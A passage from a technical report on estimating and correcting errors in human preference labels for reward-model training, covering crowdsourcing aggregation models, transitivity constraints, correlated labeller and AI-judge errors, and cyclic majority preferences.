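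As with the cycle count in the previous section, there is a second solution in which labellers are usually wrong. Karger, Oh and Shah (2011), in *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*, rule it out by assuming that labellers are, on average, right more than half the time. The assumption that labellers make errors independently is just as important, because shared errors increase agreement and make labellers look more reliable than they are.

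Most datasets have many labellers who each label a different set of pairs, so an iterative method is more practical. Dawid and Skene proposed the standard one in 1979 to classify patients from the judgements of several clinicians. It uses expectation-maximisation, which alternates between two steps. The E-step takes the current error rates and calculates the probability that each label is right. The M-step then updates each labeller's error rate:

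$$e_k = \frac{1}{|S_k|}\sum_{l\in S_k} P(\text{label } l \text{ is wrong}),$$

where $S_k$ is the set of labels from labeller $k$. If someone's 50 labels have an average probability of 38% of being wrong, that person's new error rate is 38%. In the original method, the E-step uses only labels for the same item. A developer who replaces it with the factor-graph calculation can also learn from cycles, because a labeller whose labels often conflict with more reliable ones will get a higher error rate.

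Karger and colleagues note that the method's result is highly sensitive to the starting values, since expectation-maximisation can settle on a solution that is only locally optimal. Estimates of labeller accuracy are also imprecise when samples are small. Even with the true answers to 40 pairs, the estimated accuracy of a labeller who is right 80% of the time would have a standard error of 6 percentage points.

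*Bayesian Crowdsourcing with Constraints* (Traganitis and Giannakis, 2020) reduces the problem of small samples by starting with a prior for each labeller. For questions with two possible answers, the prior used on three of its four main datasets is equivalent to having already seen the labeller give two right answers and one wrong one for each answer that could be true. A labeller who has given only three labels therefore can't receive an estimated accuracy of 100%.

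Their method is close to the factor graph described here because it also combines unknown reliabilities with constraints. Each constraint states that two items must have the same answer or different answers. In preference data, the answers must be the same when a pair is shown twice in a different order, and different when one question asks which response is better and the other asks which is worse. The method uses a mean-field approximation, which treats the unknowns as independent and updates each one using the current probabilities of the others. If an item must match another whose answer is 90% certain, its log-odds move by $0.8\eta$ towards that answer, where $\eta$ is the weight on constraints.

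Traganitis and Giannakis tested this on four main crowdsourcing datasets, including one on whether one sentence implies another and one on whether a sentence is positive or negative. As they added randomly chosen constraints, performance improved and overtook that of methods that used none. It improved more when they chose constraints linking items the labellers were unsure about to items with more certain answers. The experiments support combining labels with constraints, but they don't test transitivity, which involves three unknowns at once. The method needs a good starting point, which they got by first running it without constraints.

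### Crowd-BT

Crowd-BT is designed for pairwise labels and learns a score for each item along with each labeller's reliability. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, give labeller $k$ a probability $\eta_k$ of reporting the true preference and set

$$P(\text{labeller } k \text{ chooses } i \text{ over } j) = \eta_k\,\sigma(s_i-s_j) + (1-\eta_k)\,\sigma(s_j-s_i).$$

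When $\eta_k = 1$, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. When $\eta_k = 0.5$, the probability is one half whatever the scores are, so the labels from someone who guesses have no effect on the ranking. When $\eta_k = 0$, the model treats every label as reversed. Labels can be reversed if a labeller has misread the instructions and always picks the worse item.

Crowd-BT has no separate transitivity factors because scores can't form a cycle. When labels form a cycle, the model still fits one set of scores to them, and the misfit is accounted for by a combination of close scores and unreliable labellers. If two scores are nearly equal, even a perfect labeller has a probability close to one half of choosing either item. Disagreement about near-ties therefore lowers a labeller's estimated reliability only slightly, which is an advantage over methods that give each labeller the same error rate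 on every pair.

Chen and colleagues fit the model by alternating between estimating the scores and estimating the reliabilities. They also give each item one imaginary win and one imaginary loss against a reference item. Without these, the scores may have no finite solution, for example if one group of items wins every comparison with another group.

In a simulation with 100 items, 4,000 labels and an average labeller accuracy of 67%, the ordinary Bradley–Terry model put 80% of pairs in the right order and Crowd-BT put 87%. When average accuracy was 33%, starting from the assumption that every labeller was perfect produced a mostly reversed ranking, with only 11% of pairs in the right order. When Chen and colleagues instead set each labeller's starting reliability from five pairs with known answers, the figure rose to 90%. A few trusted labels can therefore be very valuable if the developer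 isn't sure that most labellers are competent.

Another simulation is relevant to preference datasets with only one label per pair. Crowd-BT raised accuracy from 75% to 79% with 20 labels on each of 200 pairs, and from 85% to 96% with one label on each of 4,000 pairs. Repeated labels weren't necessary because each item appeared in many comparisons and the scores connected those comparisons. Most preference datasets lack this structure, since each response usually appears in only one or two comparisons.

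The gain was smaller with real labellers. Chen and colleagues collected 12,728 judgements from 624 people about which of two texts was harder to read, using 491 documents with known reading levels. At the best setting for each method, Crowd-BT put 69.8% of pairs in the right order, compared with 68.2% for Bradley–Terry. The labellers were quite reliable on this task, and the model estimated that about half of them were perfect, so there was little to gain from giving them different weights.

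### Message passing between labellers and labels

Karger and colleagues estimate reliability with messages instead of explicit error rates. Let $A_{ij}$ be 1 or −1 depending on labeller $j$'s answer to question $i$. Each round updates two sets of messages:

$$x_{i\to j}=\sum_{j'\neq j}A_{ij'}\,y_{j'\to i}, \qquad y_{j\to i}=\sum_{i'\neq i}A_{i'j}\,x_{i'\to j}.$$

The message $x_{i\to j}$ is a weighted vote on question $i$ by everyone except labeller $j$. The message $y_{j\to i}$ measures how well labeller $j$'s answers to other questions match the weighted votes. Each message leaves out the recipient's own contribution, which prevents a labeller's answer from being used as direct evidence for itself. The final answer is a vote weighted by the labellers' reliability.

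They prove that the error rate falls exponentially with the number of labels per question, and that no other method can reduce the number of labels needed by more than a constant factor when the mix of labellers is the least favourable. The proof assigns questions to labellers at random. In a large dataset, the graph then has few short loops, so messages carry mostly new evidence. Transitivity constraints among four responses create short loops throughout the graph, so the guarantee doesn't extend to them.

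The method also needs enough overlap between labellers. If each question gets $\ell$ labels and each labeller answers $r$ questions, the condition is

$$(\ell-1)(r-1)\,q^2 > 1,$$

where $q$ is the average of $(1-2e_k)^2$. Suppose half the labellers are right 90% of the time and half are right 60% of the time, so $q = 0.34$. With three labels per pair, each labeller must label at least six pairs. Below the threshold, Karger and colleagues found in simulations that more rounds of messages made the results worse, and that they could do no better than a majority vote. With one label per pair, the left-hand side is zero, so the condition can never hold. Developers would then need constraints or scores to connect the pairs.

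In *Variational Inference for Crowdsourcing*, Liu, Peng and Ihler (2012) show that majority voting and this message-passing algorithm are both special cases of belief propagation, with different priors over labellers' reliability. They also show that their mean-field method is closely related to expectation-maximisation. In their tests, performance depended critically on the prior. With a suitable prior, belief propagation and the mean-field method were both competitive with more complicated models, so developers may gain more from a realistic prior than from a different algorithm.

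### Estimating corruption from cycles alone

Cycle-edge message passing estimates how corrupt each comparison is without modelling labellers. Lerman and Shi (2019) designed it in *Robust Group Synchronization via Cycle-Edge Message Passing* for problems such as working out camera orientations from the measured rotations between cameras. If the measurements are correct, combining the rotations around a cycle returns the first camera to its starting orientation. The cycle's inconsistency, $d_L$, is the distance between the orientation the measurements give and the starting one.

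The algorithm first estimates the corruption of each comparison as the average inconsistency of the cycles that contain it. It then recalculates this average, giving more weight to cycles whose other comparisons look clean:

$$s_{ij}(t+1)=\frac{\sum_L w_L\,d_L}{\sum_L w_L}, \qquad w_L=\exp\Big(-\beta_t\sum_{ab\in L,\;ab\neq ij}s_{ab}(t)\Big).$$

The parameter $\beta_t$ increases with each round, so cycles with suspicious comparisons gradually stop counting.

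Setting $d_L$ to 1 for a cyclic triple and 0 for a consistent one adapts the method to preference labels. In the four-response example, "D beats A" starts with a corruption estimate of 1 because both of its triples are cyclic. "B beats C" starts at 0, and the other four labels start at 0.5. Those four fall to 0.12 after one round with $\beta = 2$, then to 0.02 after the next with $\beta = 4$. The algorithm has isolated "D beats A", but its estimate of 1 is not a probability, and the exact chance that this label is wrong is still 65%.

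The adaptation also loses the property that the original method depends on. Lerman and Shi prove that if all the other comparisons in a cycle are correct, the cycle's inconsistency equals the corruption of the remaining one. Correct preference labels don't always determine the remaining one. If two responses are adjacent in the ranking and all other labels are correct, no third response contradicts a reversed label between them, so the adaptation estimates that label's corruption as zero.

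For the problems Lerman and Shi study, their algorithm is guaranteed to identify the corrupted comparisons exactly, even if an adversary chose which ones to corrupt, as long as the share of corrupted cycles for each comparison is low enough. Preference labels would be closer to those problems if labellers also recorded how much better one response was, because the differences in quality around a cycle should add up to zero. When labellers record only which response they prefer, the method is better suited to ranking labels from most to least suspect than to estimating their error probabilities.

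### Constraints between claims

Labels can also conflict across prompts. A labeller might prefer an answer that says a medicine is safe during pregnancy, then, for another prompt, prefer an answer that says it is dangerous. If the labeller chose both answers for their accuracy, at least one label is wrong. But the labeller may have chosen one of them for its clarity, so the constraint should be soft.

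Weighted MaxSAT assigns a weight to each statement and constraint, and the solver looks for the true and false values that minimise the total weight of those violated. Taking negative logarithms turns the factor graph's product into this kind of sum, in which reversing a label adds $\ln\big((1-e_k)/e_k\big)$ and breaking a constraint adds $\lambda_c$. In the cycle with unequal labellers, reversing either of the more reliable labels adds 2.20 and reversing "C beats A" adds 0.41, so the solver reverses "C beats A". When all labels have the same weight and transitivity is a hard constraint, the solution is a Kemeny ranking.

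*Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) introduces ConCoRD, a method that uses this approach. ConCoRD corrects a language model's answers rather than human labels, but it shows how to obtain constraints without writing them by hand. The language model generates candidate answers with probabilities. A second model, trained to predict whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, estimates the constraints between them. In one example, the language model's most likely answer for the capitals of both Afghanistan and Georgia is Tbilisi. The second model detects the contradiction, and the solver changes the answer for Afghanistan to Kabul.

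One parameter sets the balance between the original answers and the constraints, and a confidence threshold excludes relations the second model is unsure about. Mitchell and colleagues tuned both on questions with known answers. They also changed the factors for implications because a general claim can imply many others, and a few mistakes among those could otherwise make the solver reject a true claim.

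One test of ConCoRD used 12,636 facts about 85 entities, such as whether a lion can drink liquids. For the smaller of two question-answering models, ConCoRD raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.83 to 0.91, and the share of relevant constraints that the answers satisfied from 84% to 92%. When the dataset's own constraints replaced the estimated ones, this share rose to 93%, but the F1 score was only 0.86. The answers in this comparison became more consistent but less accurate, so the number of contradictions a correction method removes isn't a reliable basis for choosing it.

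Weighted MaxSAT returns one combination of labels, without a probability for each label. In the unequal cycle, the solver's order A, B, C has a 64% chance of being correct, but its output would look the same if the chance were 99%. Internal coherence maximisation, Wen and colleagues' method for labelling data without human supervision, also searches for a single high-scoring set of labels. Belief propagation instead estimates the probability of each label, which is the total probability of all the combinations that contain it. AISI asks whether such Bayesian methods could help separate aligned from misaligned solutions in consistency training. Consistency alone can't separate them if both satisfy the constraints equally well, as happens when a labeller reverses every preference.

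### Flip, drop or soften

Once a developer has posterior label probabilities, there are three main ways to use them in training. The developer can flip labels that are probably wrong, drop them, or keep every pair and train on the probability itself. If $w$ is the probability that a label is right, the loss for this soft target is

$$L=-w\log\sigma\big(r(\text{chosen})-r(\text{rejected})\big)-(1-w)\log\sigma\big(r(\text{rejected})-r(\text{chosen})\big).$$

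With $w = 1$ this is the usual loss, and with $w = 0$ it is the loss for the flipped label. With $w = 0.5$ the pair pulls the two scores together, whereas a dropped pair affects neither score.

The table shows the effect of each option on the cycle with unequal labellers. Flipping and dropping affect only the label "C beats A", while softening replaces all three labels with their posterior probabilities. The last column gives the scores that minimise the loss if the developer fits only these three responses.

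| Treatment | Expected share of remaining labels that are wrong | Fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all labels | 38% | A, B and C equal |
| Flip "C beats A" | 20% | A above B above C, with gaps that grow without limit |
| Drop "C beats A" | 19% | A above B above C, with gaps that grow without limit |
| Soften all three | Not applicable | A 0.94 above B, and B 0.94 above C |

All three treatments recover the most probable order, but flipping and dropping treat the remaining labels as certain when about a fifth of them are likely to be wrong. In practice, other prompts and limits on training would keep the reward gaps finite. Softening preserves the uncertainty, and its loss equals the expected loss on the true preferences, given the posterior probabilities. This holds even though the errors in a cycle are related, because the expected total loss depends only on each label's own probability.

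Flipping a label makes the most sense when the developer needs definite labels and the posterior probabilities are close to 0 or 1. Dropping the pair is safer when the evidence against its label is strong but the constraint is doubtful, though the pair may be informative. A less drastic option is to reduce the label's weight in the loss, as reliability-weighted preference optimisation does.

Errors in the estimated probabilities carry over into soft targets. If loopy belief propagation gives a label a 72% chance of being wrong when the correct figure is 65%, the reward model will learn too large a gap in favour of the response the label rejected. Soft targets can also mislead when two responses are nearly equal. Suppose 20 people label such a pair and vote 11 to 9. With an assumed error rate of 20%, the posterior probability that the majority chose the better response is 94%, but the chance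 that a person prefers that response may be only about 55%. Training on 94% would greatly exaggerate the difference. For near-ties, the preference probability from a model such as Crowd-BT, which allows for close scores, is a better target.

The reward model's predictions can also be used in the calculation. *Robust Deep Learning from Crowds with Belief Propagation* (2021) alternates between inferring the true labels and training a neural network, using the network's predictions as a prior for each label. Applied to preferences, this would add a factor to every pair, including pairs that no constraint covers. If someone with a 20% error rate chose A but the reward model gives B a 90% chance of being better, the probability that the label is right falls from 80% to 31%. This assumes that the reward model's prediction is independent evidence. If the model learned it from the same label, or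 from labellers with the same bias, the prediction may just contain the same error.

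## Shared errors and doubtful constraints: theory

The methods described so far assume that labellers make independent errors and that the constraints are true. When labellers share a wrong criterion, their errors may cause no contradictions, so counting cycles underestimates the error rate. It overestimates the error rate when true preferences are cyclic. Collecting more labels of the same kind solves neither problem. Developers need to know which labeller gave each label, collect some labels in a different way, or bring in information from outside the dataset.

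### Consistent labels that are wrong

A labeller who always picks the longer response never produces a cycle, because A can't be longer than B, B longer than C and C longer than A. The same holds for any criterion that gives each response a single value, such as how confident it sounds. If length is unrelated to quality, half of the length-based labels are wrong, but an error rate estimated from the number of cycles would be zero.

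Now suppose that labellers judge 20% of triples purely by length, and that the remaining triples have independent errors at a rate of 10%. The true error rate is

$$0.2\times 0.5+0.8\times 0.1=18\%.$$

Only the triples with independent errors can contain cycles, so the cycle rate is $0.8\times0.1\times0.9=7.2\%$. From this rate, the formula that assumes independence gives an error rate of 7.8%, less than half the true figure. Collecting more triples reduces the variance of this estimate but not its bias.

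The posterior label probabilities are wrong too. A developer who assumed independent errors at a rate of 7.8% would calculate that the label comparing the top and bottom responses in a consistent triple has a 1.3% chance of being wrong. The real chance is 12.4%, because labellers judged many of the consistent triples by length. Dropping the cyclic triples lowers the error rate only from 18% to 16.6%, and it raises the share of triples judged by length from 20% to 21.6%, because all the cyclic triples came from the more careful labellers.

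Datasets with very different error rates can have the same cycle rate. If length decided 55% of triples and the rest had independent errors at 20%, the cycle rate would again be 7.2%, but 36.5% of the labels would be wrong. Comparing more responses per prompt would show that some prompts have no cycles while others have many, but it would not show whether the prompts without cycles were judged by length or by perfect labellers, since neither produces cycles. If perfect labellers had judged the 20% of triples that were judged by length in the earlier example, the cycle counts would look the same and the true error rate would be 8%.

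### How many labellers a panel is worth

Asking several people to label each pair helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Let $r$ be the correlation between two labellers' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the two are always wrong together. The average of $n$ labellers' errors then has the same variance as the average of

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

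independent ones. Five labellers with a correlation of 0.3 count as about 2.3. A hundred count as 3.3, and no number of labellers can exceed $1/r$, which is also about 3.3.

The formula gives the variance of an average, but the accuracy of a majority vote also depends on how the errors come to be shared. Suppose five labellers are each wrong 20% of the time. On 30% of pairs they all give the same answer for the same reason, and on the rest they err independently, so the correlation between their errors is 0.3. The majority is then wrong on 10.1% of pairs, compared with 5.8% if all errors were independent. Adding labellers can't bring the 10.1% below 6%.

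Unanimity is also much weaker evidence when labellers share errors. With five independent labellers, a unanimous label would be wrong about 0.1% of the time, but in this example it is wrong 11% of the time. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) warns of the same problem in safety assessments, which can be badly flawed if assessors misjudge how pieces of evidence are correlated, even when each piece is correct.

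The clearest measurements of shared errors come from AI judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven companies decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither, and treated the answer chosen by most of 100 human annotators as correct. On the main dataset, the average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. The first five alone were equivalent to 90% of that number. The majority vote was right on 72% of items, compared with about 94% if the judges had been independent with the same individual error patterns. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time.

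Kohli tried two better ways to aggregate votes, the Dawid–Skene method and weighting by accuracy, but they closed at most 11% of the gap even with access to the correct answers. *SynthAVE* (2026) found a similar limit for 21 AI judges, whose average error correlation of 0.36 made them equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a judge from a new family helped more than adding another from a family already included.

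People may share fewer errors than language models do. Kohli reports between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes for human annotators on his three datasets. But the majority human answer was treated as correct there, so an error most people make would not have counted as an error. AISI's *Cognitive Science* agenda includes the question of whether pooling several raters' judgements, weighted by their confidence, could reduce systematic human error, but pooling can remove only the part of the error that the raters don't share.

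### When agreement looks like accuracy

Shared errors also distort estimates of how reliable each labeller is. Suppose labellers 1 and 2 always choose the longer response, length is unrelated to quality, and labeller 3 is right 90% of the time. Labellers 1 and 2 agree on every pair, and each agrees with labeller 3 on half of them. The agreement equations from the previous section then have a solution in which labellers 1 and 2 are perfect and labeller 3 is guessing. A developer who weighted the labels by these estimates would discard labeller 3's labels, the only useful ones. Checking for cycles would reinforce the mistake, because only labeller 3 produces any.

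*Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* (Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues, 2015) allows for shared errors by adding a layer of hidden variables between the truth and the labels. The paper is about classifiers, but the model also applies to labellers. Each labeller belongs to a group, and each group has a hidden opinion about every item. The group's opinion depends on the truth, and the labeller's answer depends only on the group's opinion, with independent errors at both steps. Labellers can therefore share mistakes more often than chance only if they are in the same group.

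The method finds the groups without knowing any true answers. Record a choice of the left-hand response as 1 and of the right-hand one as −1, and randomise the order so that each side is better half the time. If labellers $i$ and $j$ err independently, the covariance of their labels is $r_{ij}=\rho_i\rho_j$, where $\rho$ is the reliability measure used earlier, equal to one minus twice the error rate. For any four independent labellers, $r_{ij}r_{kl}$ and $r_{il}r_{kj}$ are then equal, since both are the product of all four reliabilities. Jaffe and colleagues add up the discrepancies:

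$$s_{ij}=\sum_{k,l\neq i,j}\big|r_{ij}r_{kl}-r_{il}r_{kj}\big|.$$

A high score suggests that $i$ and $j$ belong to the same group. A clustering algorithm uses these scores to sort the labellers into groups. The developer can then apply an ordinary method that assumes independent errors, first within each group to recover the group's opinion and then across groups to estimate the truth.

In a simulation with 20 classifiers and 10,000 items, this method came close to the best possible accuracy when groups contained up to six classifiers. It fell further short with larger groups, which made the structure harder to recover. On three datasets of cancer mutations, each with about a hundred classifiers, its error rates were 1.6%, 2.3% and 1.8%. A method that assumed independence had error rates of 1.7%, 2.8% and 2.3%, and giving it the exact accuracy of every classifier did not change those figures.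 The remaining loss therefore came from ignoring the dependence. However, every classifier in these datasets had labelled the same large set of items. Human labellers usually have far fewer pairs in common, which makes the covariances much noisier.

*Learning the Structure of Generative Models without Labeled Data* (Bach, He and colleagues, 2017) models dependence directly between sources instead of through hidden groups. Its setting is weak supervision, in which developers label data with many rough rules, such as one that marks any phrase containing "inc." as a company. The model resembles the factor graph for preference labels but adds correlation factors, which make two sources more likely to agree, whatever the true label is.

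Correlation factors matter because labellers may agree through a shared source of error rather than because they are right. Suppose two labellers who are each right 80% of the time agree about a pair. If their errors are independent, the odds that they are right are 16 to 1. With a correlation of 0.3 between their errors, the odds are 7.8 to 1. If one labeller copies the other, the odds are 4 to 1, the same as for a single label.

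Bach and colleagues find which correlation factors are needed by predicting each source's output from all the others, averaging over the unknown true answer. A penalty on the size of the weights pushes most of them to zero, and the remaining ones form the dependence structure. For $n$ sources with pairwise correlations, the number of unlabelled items that guarantees recovery of the exact structure grows roughly as $n\log n$. The guarantee requires that the true distribution belongs to the model family, each source adds information about the dependencies, and no real dependence is too weak to detect. On practical text-extraction tasks, the learned structures raised F1 by 1.5 points on average. *Learning Dependency Structures for Weak Supervision Models* (2019) later reduced the amount of data needed and gained up to 4.6 points over methods that assume independence.

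### Which group is right

These models can detect that some labellers share errors, but the labels may not be enough to identify which labellers do. Suppose five people label the same pairs. Labellers 1 and 2 agree with each other 82% of the time, and any other two agree 68% of the time. One explanation is that everyone is right on 80% of pairs, and that 1 and 2 share a criterion that causes some of their errors. Another is that 1 and 2 are right on 90% of pairs and make independent errors, while the other three are right on 72.5% and share a criterion that causes some of theirs.

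Under the hidden-group model, both explanations give every combination of labels the same probability. The model has two hidden variables, one behind labellers 1 and 2 and one behind the rest, and the labels don't show which one is quality. No algorithm can choose between the explanations without a further assumption, such as that the larger group is right. Jaffe and colleagues acknowledge that their model is not identifiable in general, but argue that the ambiguities they list don't affect their algorithm.

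With a modest number of trusted labels, the developer could usually tell whether labeller 1 is right 80% or 90% of the time. If the true answers are known for 100 pairs, the standard error of a labeller's estimated accuracy is at most 4 percentage points when the true value is 80% or more. Trusted labels also solve the length problem. From a random sample of 400, the developer could estimate the earlier mixture's 18% error rate with a standard error of 1.9 points, however the errors are related. This works only if the people who supply the trusted labels don't share the bias. Developers can also use a few clean labels during training, and a later section compares this method with others.

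Other information can help when trusted labels are scarce. A developer can easily measure length and check how often labelled rankings match it. In the mixture, 32% of triples would have exactly the ranking that length predicts, against about 15% if length played no part. A match doesn't prove bias, since longer answers may be better, but it shows where to use the trusted labels. *Inferring Generative Model Structure with Static Analysis* (2017) introduces Coral, a system that predicts which labelling rules are dependent by analysing their code for shared inputs, before using any of their outputs. It scored 3.8 F1 points higher than learning these dependencies from the labels. For human labellers, the equivalent would be a record of who received the same instructions or training.

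### Mistakes and differences of taste

Labellers who disagree because they want different things create a similar problem. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous choices between two responses reveal only the share of people who choose each. An even split could mean that everyone is choosing at random, that half the labellers firmly prefer A and half firmly prefer B, or that nobody has a preference but the form required an answer. All three produce the same data, but the first should be handled by removing noise, the second by modelling groups of users, and the third by adding a "no preference" option.

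Asking the same person twice separates random choice from lasting disagreement. Suppose 70% of labels favour A. Two labels from different people will disagree 42% of the time. If everyone prefers A but makes random errors 30% of the time, two labels from the same person will also disagree 42% of the time. But if 75% of people prefer A, 25% prefer B and everyone makes random errors 10% of the time, two labels from the same person will disagree only 18% of the time. Saravanan and colleagues show that the gap between these two rates exactly measures the lasting part of the disagreement, as long as repeated answers are independent given the person's preference. If someone remembers a mistaken first answer and repeats it, the error will look like a lasting preference.

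Even persistent disagreement may not reflect a difference of taste. A labeller who always chooses the longer response will choose it again when asked a second time, so repeated labels can't distinguish a preference for detail from a lazy shortcut. The paper explicitly doesn't treat all persistent disagreement as meaningful. Its experiments use only synthetic data built to match its theorems, so they confirm the mathematics but don't show how real labellers behave.

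Choices among three responses carry information that anonymous pairwise labels lack. If half of all labellers rank the responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, every pair splits evenly, just as it would if all six rankings were equally common. When asked for their favourite of the three, however, nobody in the first population chooses B, while a third of the second population does. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this for normally distributed preferences. Infinitely many patterns of correlation between responses fit the same pairwise data, and best-of-three choices identify the right one. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) likewise argues for collecting three-way preferences when labellers differ. Three pairwise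 labels can also provide this information if one person gives all of them and the dataset records this, because together they show that person's ranking.

### Majorities that form cycles

A group can have cyclic preferences even when each of its members has a perfectly good ranking. Suppose three labellers compare three responses:

| Labeller | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C |
| 2 | B, C, A |
| 3 | C, A, B |

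Suppose labellers 1 and 3 prefer A to B, labellers 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and labellers 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each majority is two to one, and together they form a cycle, a problem the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. None of the labellers made a mistake, so reversing any of the majority labels to remove the cycle would misrepresent what most of the group prefers.

If three labellers each held one of the six possible rankings at random, their majority preferences would form a cycle in one of every 18 triples on average. Under the cycle formula, this would appear as an error rate of 5.9%. Real labellers agree more than that, so these cycles should be rarer, but a developer can't assume that majority preferences are transitive.

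A reward model that gives each response a single score has to rank the responses, so it can't represent a cycle even if the cycle is left in the data. With equal numbers of labels on each pair in Condorcet's example, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives A, B and C the same score. If the dataset has twice as many labels for A–B and B–C as for C–A, A scores 0.17 above B and B scores 0.17 above C. A comes first only because the developer collected more labels for some pairs than for others.

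In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) show that this sensitivity is general. Even if each person's preferences follow a Bradley–Terry model, the pooled preferences don't. Direct preference optimisation trains a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. They prove that, when the labels come from such a mixture of people, it ranks each response by its chance of beating a randomly drawn alternative. The ranking therefore depends on the alternatives, even with unlimited data, and they note that similar reasoning covers RLHF. The average reward across groups of people can't be recovered from anonymous labels, but a partial correction is possible if each label comes with a second one from the same person.

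### The chance that a cycle is real

When some true preferences are cyclic, a contradiction may be an accurate record. Let $\pi$ be the share of triples that are truly cyclic. Such a triple still looks cyclic if the labeller gets all three pairs right, or all three wrong. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{real}\mid\text{cycle})=\frac{\pi\big[(1-e)^3+e^3\big]}{\pi\big[(1-e)^3+e^3\big]+(1-\pi)\,e(1-e)}.$$

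The table gives the result when 5% of triples are truly cyclic.

| Error rate | Triples that look cyclic | Chance that an observed cycle is real | Chance that a given label in it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17.8% | 15% | 34% |
| 10% | 12.2% | 30% | 26% |
| 5% | 8.8% | 49% | 18% |
| 1% | 5.8% | 84% | 5% |

Enforcing transitivity therefore becomes riskier as labels become more accurate. Careful labellers produce few false cycles, so a larger share of the cycles are real. A hard constraint forces the developer to reverse a label in every cycle. If all three labels are equally reliable and the developer picks one at random, the overall error rate rises from 20% to 21.9%, from 5% to 6.9%, or from 1% to 2.7%, and in the last case the correction adds more errors than the labellers made.

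Real cycles also inflate the estimated error rate. If the true error rate is 5%, the 8.8% of triples that look cyclic imply a rate of 9.8%. A shared preference for longer responses lowers the estimate, so a developer could get a plausible figure from two large errors that cancel out. The audits in the next section address how often people's preferences are truly cyclic.

### Choosing the weight of a soft constraint

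A soft constraint can represent the belief that transitivity usually holds. If each of the six possible rankings of three responses has a weight of 1 and each of the two cycles has a weight of $e^{-\lambda}$ (where this $e$ is the mathematical constant), the share of cyclic triples expected before seeing any labels is

$$\pi=\frac{e^{-\lambda}}{3+e^{-\lambda}}.$$

A weight of $\lambda = 0$ corresponds to 25% cyclic triples, a weight of 1 to 11% and a weight of 3 to 1.6%. A developer who believes that 5% of triples are cyclic would set $\lambda$ to about 1.85.

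With that weight, the method enforces transitivity only when labels are unreliable enough to justify it. A weighted MaxSAT solver compares the penalty for leaving the cycle, 1.85, with the penalty for reversing a label, $\ln((1-e)/e)$. The reversal penalty is 1.39 at an error rate of 20%, so the solver breaks the cycle, but it rises to 2.94 at 5%, so the solver leaves the labels unchanged. The threshold is an error rate of 13.6%, where the two penalties are equal. Belief propagation has no such threshold and gives the probabilities in the table, which a developer can use as soft targets.

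Learning $\lambda$ from the data is harder. One could treat it like the weights that Bach and colleagues learn, and fit it together with the error rate to maximise the likelihood of the observed labels. But if a single labeller judges each triple once, and all rankings are equally likely beforehand, the only information the labels give about $\lambda$ and the error rate is the cycle rate. A dataset with 5% errors and 5% real cycles has the same cycle rate as one with 9.8% errors and no real cycles. Both explanations have the same likelihood, so more data of this kind can't distinguish them.

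Repeated labels supply the missing number. If the same labeller judges a pair twice with independent errors, the two labels differ with probability $d=2e(1-e)$. Writing $c$ for the cycle rate, we can solve for the share of real cycles:

$$\pi=\frac{c-d/2}{1-2d}.$$

If 8.8% of triples are cyclic and 9.5% of repeated labels change, the estimate is 5%. With 1,000 triples and 1,000 repeated pairs, its standard error is about 1.2 points.

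This estimate still assumes that all pairs have the same error rate. In the earlier Bradley–Terry example, where errors were concentrated on close pairs, 7.5% of triples were cyclic and about 25% of repeated labels would change. The formula then gives a share of real cycles of −10%, which is impossible. A negative result is easy to notice, but a milder version of the same problem would give a plausible estimate that is too low. It would be better to estimate a separate error probability for each pair, or to tune $\lambda$ on triples with trusted labels, as Mitchell and colleagues did with known answers. If 5% of triples were real cycles, a sample of 200 trusted triples would estimate that share with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points.

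### One labeller per triple or several

Developers who collect new labels must decide whether one person should judge all three pairs in a triple. If one person does, transitivity is a more reliable constraint, because differences of taste between people can't cause a cycle. But the three labels share whatever criterion that person uses. If three people judge one pair each, their errors are less alike, and a bias held by some of them is more likely to cause a contradiction. But labels from people with different tastes can also contradict each other when nobody has made a mistake.

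Two examples show the size of each effect. In the first, the mixture from the start of this section, one labeller in five judges by length and the others make independent errors 10% of the time. In the second, no labeller makes errors, but 80% rank the responses A, B, C and 20% rank them C, B, A.

| | One labeller per triple | A different labeller for each pair |
|---|---|---|
| Length bias, 18% of labels wrong | 7.2% cyclic, implying 7.8% errors | 13.8% cyclic, implying 16.5% errors |
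| Different tastes, no labels wrong | No cycles, implying no errors | 16% cyclic, implying 20% errors |

Splitting the triples between labellers recovers most of the hidden error in the first population, but misses some because two labellers who both judge by length make matching mistakes. In the second population, the same design estimates an error rate of 20% even though no labels are wrong. That 20% is the share of labels that differ from the majority preference, and correcting them would erase the minority preference.

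On questions with a correct answer, such as which of two proofs is valid, differences of taste matter little, so it makes sense to split each triple's comparisons among several people. On questions of style, one labeller per triple is safer. This also takes less reading, since one person reads three responses, while three people comparing one pair each read six in total.

A developer who doesn't know which problem is larger can use both designs on part of the data. A higher cycle rate with separate labellers shows that people differ in some lasting way. Both rows of the table have this pattern, so the gap alone doesn't show whether the cause is bias or taste. Saravanan and colleagues suggest collecting repeated labels on a small calibration subset and ordinary labels elsewhere. Their guarantee requires about 15,000 repeated labels to classify the disagreement on a single pair with 95% confidence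 when it lies 0.1 from the decision threshold, though their simulations needed far fewer. The repeated labels therefore probably have to be pooled across many pairs. Once the developer knows how much lasting disagreement there is, trusted labels on questions with correct answers can show how much of it is bias.

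## What audits of human preference labels show

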